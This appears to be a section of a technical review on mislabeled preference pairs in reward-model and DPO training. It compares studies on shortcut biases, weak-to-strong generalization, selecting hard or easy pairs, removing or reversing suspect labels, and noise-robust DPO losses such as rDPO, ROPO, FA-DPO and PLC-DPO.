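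Reward models often learn shortcuts, which are features that correlate with the chosen response in training but don't make a response better. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025) lists length, an agreeable tone and flattery as examples. A reward model that relies on a shortcut does well on data like its training set but badly on data where the feature no longer correlates with quality. It will contradict correct labels on pairs where the better response is short or blunt.

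Wu measured how reward models' preference for length grows when labels carry less information. When the models were trained on the original HH-RLHF labels, their scores had a correlation of 0.16 with response length. When half of the labels were reversed at random, which leaves nothing to learn about quality, the correlation was 0.39. So reward models can favor long responses even when the labels do not. A model's disagreement with a label is therefore weaker evidence of label error when the label favors the shorter response, and Singhal and colleagues found that most strongly contradicted pairs have labels that do.

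A developer can test for some of these shortcuts by changing one feature of a response and scoring it again. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) provides prompts that make a language model rewrite a response to be vaguer or use less jargon. If a reward model favors the rejected response in a pair only when that response contains jargon, the model's preference is weak evidence that the label is wrong.

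Reward models can also inherit preferences from the language models they are built on. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) examined ten leading reward models, some built on Google's Gemma and others on Meta's Llama. They asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each model score every word in its vocabulary as an answer. Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success", higher, while Gemma-based models favored words about relationships, such as "friends". An earlier study by some of the same researchers compared two reward models that one developer had trained on the same preference data. One gave its highest scores to versions of "Freedom" and the other to versions of "Love".

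The same difference appeared in the probabilities the original pretrained models assigned to these words, so it existed before any preference training. To see whether training removes it, Christian and colleagues built reward models on Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B with identical data and settings. With 77,000 pairs, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed about the same. Closing most of the gap between these two models took roughly 100,000 pairs or more, and that many pairs did not close the gap between either of them and a third model, Qwen. Another team's pair of reward models still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 pairs, perhaps because the training method was designed to preserve features of the base model.

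Neither "freedom" nor "love" is a mistake, so this doesn't show that either reward model is wrong. But when one response in a pair praises independence and the other praises family, a reward model may contradict the label because of a bias inherited from its base model. A second reward model built on a different base can expose that bias, unless both bases share it.

**Safety behavior.** A model that has learned to continue text and follow instructions may favor answering a harmful request over refusing it. No one seems to have measured this tendency directly on preference pairs. Christian and colleagues cite experiments in which filtering pretraining data reduced risks from attacks on the finished model, which suggests that pretraining instills some unsafe tendencies. The closest measurement comes from Verhoeven and colleagues, whose reward models easily predicted compliant responses but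 had to memorize refusals.

Preference training can overcome this in obvious cases. In one HH-RLHF pair, a user asks for a singer's home address. The ten reward models that Wang and colleagues trained favored the refusal by an average of 9.16 points. When the researchers reversed or softened labels that conflicted with the reward models' scores and trained language models with the resulting reward models, responses to harmful prompts improved clearly and helpfulness improved less. This suggests that many of the conflicting safety labels were wrong. It doesn't show how often an untrained prior is wrong, because the reward models had already learned from tens of thousands of other safety labels.

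### When the model knows more than the labeler

As models improve, they should more often be right when they disagree with a label. The classic test of this idea is by Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a study from OpenAI. They wanted to know whether people could supervise models more capable than themselves, and used a weak model in place of the people:

1. Train a small model on correct labels for a task, and use it to label new examples. Some of these labels are wrong.
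2. Train a much stronger model on the weak model's labels.
3. Train another copy of the strong model on correct labels, to find out how well it could have done.

They summarize the result as the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (strong model on weak labels − weak model) / (strong model on correct labels − weak model)

If the weak model is 60% accurate, and the strong model reaches 75% when trained on the weak model's labels and 90% when trained on correct ones, the PGR is 15/30, or 50%. A strong model that copied the weak model, including its errors, would have a PGR of zero.

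When GPT-4 was trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model, it typically recovered about half of the performance gap between the two models across 22 language datasets. Burns and colleagues explain that a strong model already has much of the relevant knowledge from pretraining, so the labels only need to bring it out.

All of these datasets offered two answers, as a preference pair does, so the break-even rule applies. A strong model that is more accurate than its labels is right in most of its disagreements with them. If the weak labels are 70% accurate, the model is 80% accurate, and they disagree on 20 of every 100 examples, the model is right in 15 of those 20 disagreements, or 75%.

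But the method did much worse on preference pairs. When Burns and colleagues tried it on the data used to train ChatGPT's reward model, the strong model recovered little of the gap. If labels are 70% accurate, the model is 71% accurate, and the two disagree on 20% of pairs, the model is right in only 52.5% of the disagreements. Reversing every label it contradicts would raise label accuracy only from 70% to 71%.

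The strong models also overfitted to errors in the weak labels. One remedy was an extra loss term that rewards confident predictions, which makes it easier for a model to keep its own answer when it differs from the label. On the language datasets, this raised the share of the gap recovered to nearly 80%. It did not work in every setting, and it would also help a model keep a misconception.

These models are old, and Burns and colleagues point out two ways the experiment differs from human labeling. First, the weak model's errors were probably unfamiliar to the strong one. Human errors are common in the text that language models learn from, so they may be easier for a strong model to imitate. Second, that text contains many correct human answers to the kinds of questions in the experiment, which may have made the right answers unusually easy to bring out. The first difference matters most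 for popular misconceptions like the one in the wing pair, which a strong model may share with a mistaken annotator.

### Iterative label refinement

Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025), in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision*, turned the idea into a method for correcting training data. They worked with demonstrations, which are example responses for a model to imitate, but the conflict between model and human is the same. Each round has five steps:

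1. Split the demonstrations into two halves.
2. Train one model on each half.
3. Have each model write new responses to the prompts in the half that it did not train on.
4. Ask a judge to compare each new response with the original demonstration.
5. Replace the original where the judge prefers the new response, changing at most 15% of the data, and train a new model from scratch.

Like held-out scoring of preference pairs, the split protects against memorized errors but not against systematic ones, which Ye and colleagues expect to be common on complex tasks.

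They tested the method on math, database queries and safe instruction-following. A small language model wrote the demonstrations, and a classifier built on the same model acted as the judge, so both were unreliable. Larger models trained on the demonstrations were more accurate than the demonstrations, as in the work of Burns and colleagues. Iterative refinement improved them further in all four settings. DPO with the same judge improved the models little or not at all, and sometimes made them worse.

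In the DPO experiments, how far labels should override the model's prior depended on how reliable the judge was. A larger β holds the model closer to the reference. With a perfect judge, smaller values of β worked better because the labels could correct errors the model had picked up from the demonstrations. With the unreliable judge, small values made performance worse, and only a large β gave any gain. But a large β also prevented the model from unlearning those errors, so the model can contradict a correct preference label because an earlier demonstration was wrong.

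Ye and colleagues also ran the method with people. Workers had one to two minutes to write each of 1,000 demonstrations and 30 seconds to a minute to make each comparison. In each of two rounds, they chose the model's response over the human one with at least moderate confidence on more than 20% of questions. In one case, the instruction was to explain a random forest. The worker had described an unmapped forest in nature, while the model correctly described a machine-learning method that combines decision trees, and another worker chose the model's answer.

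When Ye and colleagues skipped the comparison step and replaced demonstrations with the models' responses without any judge, performance got worse, even though the models were more accurate than the demonstrations on average. They suggest that training on uncurated model output may degrade a model. So a model can be right in most of its conflicts with the data and still be unsafe to use as an automatic replacement for it.

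A short calculation shows what the judge contributes. Suppose exactly one of the two responses is right. Let p be the share of conflicts in which the original is wrong, and let c be the probability that the judge picks the right one. The number of correct responses gained per conflict is

pc − (1 − p)(1 − c) = p + c − 1

Ye and colleagues write that the data improves as long as the judge picks the better response more than half the time. By this formula, that holds if the original label is wrong in at least half of the conflicts. If the label is wrong in only 37% of them, the judge must be right more than 63% of the time, because a less accurate judge would throw out more correct labels than wrong ones.

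The formula assumes that the judge is equally accurate whether the model or the label is right, but a judge who shares the model's misconceptions is less accurate when the label is right. Suppose the original label is wrong in 60% of conflicts and the judge always sides with the model. The judge is then right 60% of the time, but only repeats the model's choices, including every mistake.

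## Should hard pairs be discarded or given more weight?

Some studies find that models learn best from easy preference pairs, and others from hard ones. Much of this conflict arises because "hard" can mean that the two responses are close in quality, that the model scores them about equally, or that it scores the rejected response well above the chosen one. Models seem to learn little from pairs that are close in quality, so dropping them usually does little harm, at least on general benchmarks. Pairs of the third kind are riskier to train on because many are mislabeled, but they also include the wing pair, whose correct label contradicts a popular misconception.

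### Easy pairs and the oracle

Wibisono, Ismail and colleagues, in *Are Easier or Harder Examples Better?*, separated difficulty from other factors by assuming access to an oracle reward model, whose scores count as the truth. They measured difficulty by the reward gap. Easier pairs gave better results in reward-model training, DPO and GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples several responses to each prompt and favors those scoring above the group's average. The easiest 20% of pairs often matched or beat the full dataset. The advantage was largest for small base models and persisted when the reward estimates were noisy.

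The oracle matters because an ordinary reward model's gap doesn't distinguish difficulty from label error. The model might give a gap of −3 to both the multiplication pair, whose label is wrong, and the wing pair, whose label is right. An oracle would give the multiplication pair a negative gap and the wing pair a positive one. A small positive oracle gap therefore means that the label is right and the two responses are close in quality, so wrong labels can't explain why models learn less from such pairs.

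The wing pair is easy by this definition, however, because the correct explanation is clearly better than the popular one. The result is evidence against training on near-ties, but not against training on pairs that are clear to a good judge but hard for the model.

Lin et al., in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, also favor pairs with large reward differences. They calculated how much a reward model's measured loss differs from its expected loss, and found that this error was smaller for pairs with larger and more consistent reward differences. Filtering for such pairs improved reward models in their experiments on three open models.

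### The hardest tenth by implicit reward gap

*Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* recommends the opposite. It selects the 10% of pairs with the smallest implicit reward gap, which is the implicit reward margin of a selector model already trained with DPO. It then trains other models on these pairs.

"Smallest" here takes the sign into account, so a gap of −5 ranks ahead of a gap of 0.1. This ranking doesn't quite fit the paper's theory that DPO pushes hardest on pairs with a gap near zero. The theory is true only if no gap is negative, but real data includes some negative gaps, and the ranking puts those pairs first.

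The selection could therefore consist entirely of contradicted pairs. In *When Data is the Algorithm*, a reward model agreed with the recorded choice on only 70% to 80% of pairs in four open datasets. If the selector likewise disagrees with roughly 20% to 30% of the labels, every pair in the lowest 10% has a negative gap.

Even so, the selected pairs did slightly better than random ones. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 after DPO on a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters.

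| Dataset | Smallest-gap 10% | Random 10% | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 17.9% | 16.6% | 17.8% |
| Skywork | 20.6% | 19.6% | 18.1% |
| UltraFeedback | 18.4% | 17.5% | 18.4% |
| RLHFlow | 19.9% | 18.6% | 18.7% |

The lead over random selection is 0.9 to 1.3 points. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 questions, so sampling error alone is more than a point, though a lead on all four datasets is less likely to be luck. A random tenth of the data never fell more than 1.3 points behind the full dataset, so matching the full dataset with a small subset is weak evidence that the subset was well chosen.

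### Most positive, near zero and most negative

In *Less is More*, Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025) tested different parts of the ranking separately. They used DPO to train a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model on sets of 2,000 pairs chosen by implicit reward margin, and GPT-4 judged the results.

| Pairs used for training | TL;DR | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.5% | 84.3% | 82.9% |
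| Most positive margins | 30.8% | 92.3% | 89.8% |
| Margins near zero | 43.0% | 81.3% | 77.1% |
| Most negative margins | 19.8% | 32.0% | 37.0% |

Pairs with the most negative margins did by far the worst on every dataset. Those with the most positive margins did best on two of the three datasets, but did worse than random pairs on the TL;DR summaries. When Deng and colleagues used a separate reward model's margins instead, the most positive pairs reached 66.3% on TL;DR but fell slightly below random on HH-RLHF. Choosing easy pairs is therefore safe only if the model that measures difficulty suits the dataset.

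Training on only the most negative pairs reduced the loss as quickly as training on only the most positive pairs, so the negative pairs weren't hard to learn. This suggests that they share a consistent pattern, which could come from reversed labels or from an unusual preference, such as favoring short answers. The poor win rates aren't enough to distinguish between these two causes.

These results are hard to reconcile with those of the implicit-gap method. On UltraFeedback, the 10% of pairs with the lowest signed margins beat random pairs by about a point in the implicit-gap study, while the lowest 3% fell 46 points below random in Deng and colleagues' study. Deng and colleagues trained the model that selected their pairs on 2,000 pairs from the dataset being filtered, so its most negative pairs went against that dataset's own patterns. The implicit-gap study used a larger model that had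 already finished preference training. Its wider 10% slice should also be less extreme than the lowest 3%. Neither difference obviously explains such a large gap. Supposing that the implicit-gap method really picked pairs with margins near zero wouldn't explain it either, because those pairs also did worse than random ones.

### How the sign changes the selection

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, show how a signed score can affect a mislabeled pair. They look for pairs whose responses an external reward model scores far apart but for which the model to be trained has a small implicit margin. Such pairs have a clear winner that the model hasn't yet learned to prefer.

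In one of their pairs, the reward model scored a wrong answer 6.2 points above the right one, so the wrong answer became the chosen response. The language model had it right, with a margin of −5.5. The two versions of the score are

signed: 6.2 − (−5.5) = 11.7

absolute: |6.2| − |−5.5| = 0.7

The signed score is nearly seven times the dataset's average, so ranking by it would put this mislabeled pair among the best training data. The absolute score is below the average of 1.3. Huang and colleagues also had GPT-4 judge the top 10% of pairs by each score, and it agreed with the labels notably more often for pairs chosen by absolute score. Training on the top 40% by absolute score, rather than a random 40%, raised the length-controlled win rate by 2.5 points for an 8-billion-parameter model and 6.2 points for a 9-billion-parameter model.

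The absolute version treats the wing pair the same way. If the reward model scores the correct explanation 6.2 higher and the language model's margin is −5.5, the score is again 0.7. The method avoids many wrong labels, but it also skips pairs that could correct the language model's strongest misconceptions.

The best pairs can also differ from model to model. In *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) estimated each pair's influence, which measures how closely the update from that pair matches the update that would most help on validation data. They divided 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs into thirds by influence and continued training two small models on each third. The lowest third pushed the average margin on test pairs below zero, the highest third caused overfitting, and the middle third steadily improved both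 loss and margin. They also found that a pair can help one model and harm another, which conflicts with the claim in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* that a good subset can be reused for any model.

### MixDPO

Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, keep the hard pairs but train on them with a different loss. They measure difficulty by the gap between the two responses' ratings, which an AI judge assigned when the dataset was built. In a first test, they ran DPO on 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs from each of three difficulty levels, and win rates fell as the pairs became harder.

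They attribute this to likelihood displacement, in which DPO lowers the probability of both the chosen and rejected responses. The DPO loss depends only on the margin between the two, so it doesn't prevent this. If training lowers the log-probability of the chosen response by 5 and that of the rejected one by 25, the margin with β = 0.1 is still 0.1 × (25 − 5) = 2. The risk is greatest when the responses are similar, because lowering the probability of one tends to lower that of the other.

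Their method, MixDPO, has three steps:

1. Sort the pairs from the largest rating difference to the smallest.
2. Train with DPO on the pairs whose ratings differ by at least 0.5.
3. Train on the remaining 7,387 pairs, about 12% of UltraFeedback, with a supervised loss.

The supervised loss for a chosen response of T tokens is

−(1/T) × Σ log π(token t | prompt, earlier tokens)

It raises the probability of the chosen response and ignores the rejected one.

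| Model and method | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, before preference training | 3.7% | 10.2% | 3.9% |
| Llama 3 8B, DPO | 9.4% | 16.8% | 20.4% |
| Llama 3 8B, Selective DPO | 8.9% | 30.4% | 20.5% |
| Llama 3 8B, MixDPO | 14.4% | 36.7% | 16.6% |
| Mistral 7B, DPO | 5.1% | 4.7% | 10.0% |
| Mistral 7B, Selective DPO | 3.9% | 5.5% | 10.2% |
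| Mistral 7B, MixDPO | 7.7% | 6.7% | 10.2% |

MixDPO did best on AlpacaEval 2, but on Arena-Hard the Llama model did worse with it than with ordinary DPO. The method is also very sensitive to the threshold. Raising it from 0.5 to 1.5 sent about half of the dataset to the supervised step, and the Llama model's length-controlled win rate fell to 3.8%, about the same as before preference training. Pang and colleagues compared thresholds on AlpacaEval 2 itself, so the 14.4% may be somewhat optimistic.

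They also compared the full method with a version that stopped after the second step. The supervised step improved the length-controlled win rate and left the raw win rate about the same, so the hard pairs were still useful. But imitating good responses might help whether they come from hard or easy pairs. Adding the same amount of supervised training on easy pairs would test that.

A supervised loss makes sense for near-ties, because either response is worth imitating. It is less suitable for a mislabeled pair like the multiplication pair, where the model would still learn to write 418.

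Selective DPO, Gao and colleagues' method of dropping pairs with high held-out loss, performed worse here than in their own tests. It raised the Llama model's raw win rate but not its length-controlled win rate. On an instruction-tuned Llama 3 model, Selective DPO's length-controlled win rate was only 3.3%, compared with 19.5% for DPO. The training settings may partly explain this, but the method's advantage is evidently not reliable.

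### Why the studies disagree

| Study | What makes a pair hard | Source of labels | Model size | Training | Evaluation | Which pairs did better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wibisono and colleagues | Small gap under an oracle | Oracle assumed | Various | Reward model, DPO, GRPO | Comparison with full dataset | Easy |
| *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* | Low or negative implicit gap | People for SHP, automated scoring for the rest | 2B and 8B | Reward model, DPO | RewardBench, AlpacaEval 2 | Hard |
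| Deng and colleagues | Margin near zero or negative | People, GPT-4 | 3B and 8B | DPO | GPT-4 win rates | Mostly easy |
| Gao and colleagues | High held-out loss | Mostly AI | 7B to 9B | DPO | AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard | Easy |
| Huang and colleagues | Small implicit margin, ignoring sign | Reward model | 8B and 9B | SimPO, DPO | AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard | Clear winner, unsure model |
| Pang and colleagues | Small rating difference | AI ratings | 7B and 8B | DPO, then supervised | AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard, MT-Bench | Easy for DPO, hard for supervised loss |

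The papers disagree mostly because they define hard pairs differently, as the second column shows. Huang and colleagues and Wibisono and colleagues, for instance, can both be right, because a pair can have a clear winner and still leave the model unsure. Model size also matters. Easy pairs helped small models most in the oracle study, and Gao and colleagues found that larger models could use a larger share of the difficult pairs.

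Studies of reinforcement learning use "hard" in another sense. *Hard Examples Are All You Need* (2025), which measures difficulty by how poorly the base model answers a prompt, reports that GRPO on reasoning tasks gained most from the hardest prompts, by up to 47%, and least from the easiest. GRPO learns from differences in score among responses to the same prompt, so it learns nothing from a prompt that the model always answers correctly. A hard prompt can still produce an easy pair, with one right answer and one plainly wrong one.

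The case for extra weight is strongest for pairs that a careful judge finds clear but the model confidently gets wrong. None of these studies isolates those pairs. Testing whether extra weight helps would require checking the labels first, then comparing ordinary and increased weight on the same pairs.

### Removing pairs or reversing labels

In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) compared 13 ways of cleaning preference data on four datasets (a benchmark they call PrefCleanBench). They trained Llama 3 8B on each cleaned dataset, first to imitate the chosen responses and then with DPO. They scored the final responses with a reward model that was not used in the cleaning.

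Five methods of finding suspect pairs each had two versions, one that removed the pairs and one that reversed their labels. Removal gave the higher average reward in 16 of the 20 comparisons. The table shows the results for a committee of six public reward models, which flagged a pair when either a majority or all six ranked its responses in the opposite order from the label.

| Treatment | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
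|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| Majority against label: remove | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Majority against label: reverse | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| All six against label: remove | 6.28 | 4.05 | 3.27 | 5.21 |
| All six against label: reverse | 6.84 | 4.02 | 3.20 | 5.37 |

Of these treatments, only removing the pairs that a majority contradicted helped on every dataset. Reversing the labels of those pairs helped only on HH-RLHF, where other evidence also suggests that many labels are wrong. On PKU-SafeRLHF, reversing them halved the average reward.

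Removing flagged pairs generally works better than reversing their labels, and Yeh and Li explain this with a check of 100 HelpSteer2 pairs, half of them flagged. Many flagged pairs had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request for product descriptions without any product data. Reversing the label doesn't fix a bad prompt, and some of the flagged labels were already right.

Another problem with PKU-SafeRLHF is that both responses in a pair are often harmful. Reversing the label of such a pair only changes which harmful response the model imitates, while removing the pair gets rid of both. The committee may also have been wrong about many of these labels, since even recent AI judges were not very accurate on this dataset. Reversing a correct label trains the model first to imitate the worse response and then to prefer it.

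This explanation is incomplete, because removing only the pairs that all six reward models contradicted lowered the reward to 3.27, even though no pairs were reversed. Removing the larger set of pairs that a majority contradicted raised the reward to 8.48, so it is hard to see how removing only part of that set could do so much harm. A failed training run could produce this pattern, and repeating the runs with new random seeds would test that.

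Two other reward models also scored these three PKU-SafeRLHF models far below the uncleaned one. But when GPT-4o compared responses to 200 prompts, it rated each of the three at least equal to the uncleaned model on 53% to 56% of the prompts. The collapse may therefore be less severe than the average reward suggests.

The gain from majority removal is better supported. On PKU-SafeRLHF, removal raised the average reward for all five base models tested and for seven of eight training methods. But with a training method called CPO, it lowered the reward on HelpSteer2 from 6.92 to 4.31. The committee and the scorers are all reward models, so they may share biases that people don't have.

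Using reward models to choose which pairs to remove worked less well. Yeh and Li also trained eight reward models on each dataset and removed the pairs with the lowest average gap. On UltraFeedback, the final reward fell steadily as they removed more pairs, from 4.11 with none removed to 3.73 with 40% removed.

### What win rates miss

An overall win rate can hide a large loss on a small topic. In the datasets that *When Data is the Algorithm* examined, planning, editing, brainstorming and role playing each made up only 2% to 6% of the data. Suppose planning accounts for 4% of AlpacaEval's 805 questions, and a filter removes so many planning pairs from the training data that the win rate on those questions falls from 50% to 25%. The overall win rate falls by one point, which is within sampling error.

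Averages over several benchmarks can also hide losses. The same paper trained a Llama 3.1 model on a dataset of code preferences and tested it on 14 tasks. The average rose only from 50.1 to 50.2, but the score on a coding test rose from 57.9 to 70.7 and the score on a set of science questions fell from 55.0 to 45.1.

Data selection can cause measurable losses. Reward models trained on data selected with the implicit-gap method do worse on the reasoning part of RewardBench than their overall scores suggest.

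| Dataset | Smallest-gap 10% | Random 10% | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 55.3% | 55.9% | 56.2% |
| Skywork | 61.4% | 63.4% | 83.5% |
| UltraFeedback | 69.0% | 68.9% | 70.6% |
| RLHFlow | 69.9% | 75.6% | 77.2% |

Training on the selected tenth of Skywork lowered reasoning accuracy by 22 points, but training on a random tenth lowered it nearly as much, so most of the damage came from having less data. On RLHFlow, the selected tenth lowered accuracy by 7 points and a random tenth by only about 2, so the selection itself seems to have done harm. Selective DPO, which keeps the easy pairs instead, also hurt reasoning, halving one model's score on grade-school math.

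On all four datasets, however, the reward models trained on the smallest-gap pairs scored 1 to 4 points higher on RewardBench's safety section than those trained on all pairs. This is reassuring about obvious safety cases, but it doesn't show how the language models trained on those pairs respond to harmful requests.

The effect on minority preferences is harder to see. Suppose 80 of 100 people prefer the long answer in the tea pair, and a filter removes the other 20 people's labels. A judge who shares the majority's taste will record a higher win rate, even though one person in five will more often get an answer they like less.

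Yeh and Li warn that automated cleaning can remove minority viewpoints, but their benchmark doesn't measure this, and neither do the other studies in the table. The closest evidence is Ghafouri and colleagues' finding that filtering out inconsistent annotators can change majority verdicts. Researchers could test for the loss directly with a dataset that keeps individual votes, such as MultiPref. They would group annotators by what they tend to prefer, train one model on all the pairs and another on the filtered pairs, and have each group judge both models.

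## Can the training loss correct each pair by itself?

A training loss that estimates whether each pair is mislabeled can make DPO much less sensitive to random label flips, without extra annotators or a second model. But the estimate depends on the margins of the model being trained, so the loss can also weaken or reverse correct labels on pairs that are hard for that model.

### Losses that assume one flip rate

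The simplest losses of this kind don't judge individual pairs at all. Eric Mitchell proposed conservative DPO (cDPO) in 2023, and Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan proposed robust DPO (rDPO) in 2024. Both assume the same flip rate ε for every pair. With m as the implicit reward margin, the losses are

cDPO: −(1 − ε) × log sigmoid(m) − ε × log sigmoid(−m)

rDPO: [ −(1 − ε) × log sigmoid(m) + ε × log sigmoid(−m) ] / (1 − 2ε)

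cDPO trains the model to give the recorded choice a probability of 1 − ε instead of 1. rDPO subtracts a share of the loss for the reversed label, which cancels the effect of flips on average.

*When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compares the losses by their gradient weights. If p is sigmoid(m), the weight is 1 − p in DPO, 1 − p − ε in cDPO, and 1 − p + ε/(1 − 2ε) in rDPO. The table gives the weights for one pair at a flip rate ε of 0.2.

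| Margin | DPO | cDPO | rDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.88 | 0.68 | 1.21 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.83 |
| +1.39 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.53 |
| +2 | 0.12 | −0.08 | 0.45 |

cDPO stops pushing the model toward the recorded choice at a margin of 1.39, where p is 0.8. rDPO never stops, and it pushes hardest on pairs where the model's ranking contradicts the recorded choice.

This works for groups of pairs, though it seems backwards for a method meant to handle wrong labels. Suppose ten similar pairs have a margin of zero and two of them have reversed labels. Each has an rDPO weight of 0.83, so the net push in the right direction is 8 × 0.83 − 2 × 0.83 = 5. Ordinary DPO would give the same total if all ten labels were correct, because each pair would have a weight of 0.5.

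Neither loss can identify the two wrong labels, because a pair's weight depends only on its margin and on a flip rate shared by all pairs. At a margin of −2, the multiplication pair, which is mislabeled, gets the same weight as the wing pair, which is correctly labeled but concerns a popular misconception. Both losses push the model toward the recorded choice in each pair.

### Dr. DPO and ROPO

Two other methods from 2024 reduce the influence of pairs that the model contradicts. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, propose Dr. DPO, whose loss is

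−β′ × log( average of sigmoid(m)^(1/β′) )

This multiplies each pair's usual gradient by sigmoid(m)^(1/β′), relative to the average pair. The multiplier at a margin of +2 is about seven times the multiplier at −2 if β′ is 1, and about 55 times if β′ is 0.5.

Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ROPO*, change the weight directly, to

4α/(1 + α)² × sigmoid(−m) × (1 + α × sigmoid(m))

With ROPO's default α of 14, the weight is about 1 at a margin of zero, 0.59 at −2 and 0.27 at −5. In DPO, the weight keeps rising toward 1 as the margin falls. Partway through training, ROPO also drops the 20% of pairs with the highest loss. For each dropped pair, it samples new responses to the same prompt from the model and builds a replacement pair with the model's own response labeled as rejected.

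The new loss makes the filter more accurate. When Liang and colleagues deliberately reversed some of the labels in the TL;DR summaries, the reversed pairs made up 60% of the fifth of the data with the highest ROPO loss, compared with about 34% of the fifth with the highest DPO loss. But the filter removes a fifth of the data even if every label is right. Both methods can suppress a mislabeled pair's effect on training, but neither can switch the label back and learn from the corrected pair.

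### FA-DPO predicts flips from features

Xu and colleagues let the flip rate vary between pairs. Their method, FA-DPO, gives each pair its own flip probability ε and uses the loss

−log( (1 − ε) × p + ε × (1 − p) )

At a margin of −2, the gradient weight is 0.23 if ε is 0.2, zero if ε is 0.5, and −0.09 if ε is 0.8. A negative weight pushes the model toward the response recorded as rejected, so this loss can reverse a label.

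A small logistic model predicts ε from six features: the average and the absolute difference of the two responses' lengths, log-likelihoods and implicit rewards. Swapping the labels would not change any of these features. FA-DPO therefore learns which kinds of pairs tend to conflict with the language model, such as those with long responses, and treats the labels of all pairs of that kind as less reliable.

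To test this, Xu and colleagues used a random logistic model built on such features to give each pair a flip probability, then reversed the labels of pairs with a probability above 0.8. They gave FA-DPO only the length features, so that it could not exactly match the rule used to reverse the labels. With 40% of UltraFeedback labels reversed, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model ranked 79% of clean test pairs correctly after FA-DPO, 67% after the next-best method and 65% after DPO.

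These gains are large, but the planted errors followed the type of rule that FA-DPO is designed to learn. A real annotator who believes the popular explanation of how airplane wings work makes errors that depend on the subject, and response length does little to predict those errors.

FA-DPO also depends on the language model being right early on. Golden HH is a version of HH-RLHF with improved chosen responses. With 20% of its labels reversed, one configuration reached 98% accuracy when the flip model was trained before the alternating updates began, and 77% without that warm-up.

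### PLC-DPO step by step

PLC-DPO, which Cho and colleagues introduced in August 2026, judges each pair by its own margin. At each update it does the following:

1. **Standardize the margin.** Subtract a running average of recent margins from m and divide by their running standard deviation. Call the result z.
2. **Weigh three states.** Score "clean" as z/0.55, "flip" as −z/0.55 and "tie" as −|z|/1.15, and add a constant to each for its starting weight. A softmax then converts the scores into three weights that add up to 1.
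3. **Combine three losses.** The clean loss is −log sigmoid(m), as in DPO. The flip loss is −log sigmoid(−m), as if the label were reversed. The tie loss is log(1 + e^|m|), which is lowest at a margin of zero. Each counts in proportion to its state's weight.
4. **Mix with ordinary DPO.** For the first 7% of training, use only DPO. After that, let the combined loss replace up to 85% of the DPO loss, depending on how clearly one state dominates.

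The model cannot lower its loss by changing the three weights, because no gradient passes through them. The numbers above are the defaults that Cho and colleagues call "aggressive".

PLC-DPO subtracts the average margin in its first step, so it can reverse a pair just because the model is learning it more slowly than the others. Suppose the average margin is 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.4, and a pair has a margin of +0.2. The model agrees with the label, but z is −1.5. If the three states start with equal weights, the pair gets a flip weight of 98%.

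With equal starting weights, the "tie" state can never have the highest weight, because either "clean" or "flip" scores higher whenever z isn't exactly zero. A larger starting weight for ties would change this, but Cho and colleagues don't list the values they used.

### Where PLC-DPO won and lost

Cho and colleagues compared six methods on 57 combinations of training dataset, base model and benchmark. A score of 50% means a method did as well as DPO trained on the same data.

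| Training data | Combinations | PLC-DPO | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 21 | 60.7% | 59.6% (ROPO) |
| Golden HH | 15 | 74.3% | 78.9% (rDPO) |
| Nectar | 14 | 50.6% | 49.9% (RE-PO) |
| ORPO-mix | 7 | 50.2% | 49.2% (Dr. DPO) |
| All | 57 | 60.5% | 55.5% (rDPO) |

PLC-DPO has the highest overall mean, but on three of the four datasets it leads the next-best method by about one point. Its overall lead is larger because rDPO did well only on Golden HH. In their experimental section, Cho and colleagues cite a paper on separating length from quality for rDPO, so the method they tested may not be the noise-correcting loss described above.

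The Golden HH result is also a reason not to take a higher win rate as evidence of corrected labels. The chosen responses in that dataset are deliberately better than the rejected ones, so few labels should be wrong, yet PLC-DPO still beat DPO by 24 points on average. Most of that gain probably came from something other than label correction, such as training less aggressively on each pair.

PLC-DPO lost to DPO in 8 of the 57 combinations, all with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on Nectar or ORPO-mix, two datasets that Cho and colleagues describe as comparatively clean. PLC-DPO's lowest score was 41.2% on MT-Bench, which has only 80 prompts, so sampling error alone is over five points. In a separate comparison with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, it scored 42.5% on MT-Bench and 45.8% on HH-RLHF prompts. With Llama 3 trained on UltraFeedback, ROPO beat it on four of seven benchmarks.

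A reward model from Skywork judged all these comparisons. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the larger Qwen model's answers instead, PLC-DPO's win rate on the 80 Vicuna prompts fell from 77% to 61%. PLC-DPO still ranked ahead of the other methods tested, but its gains may be smaller than the reward model's scores suggest.

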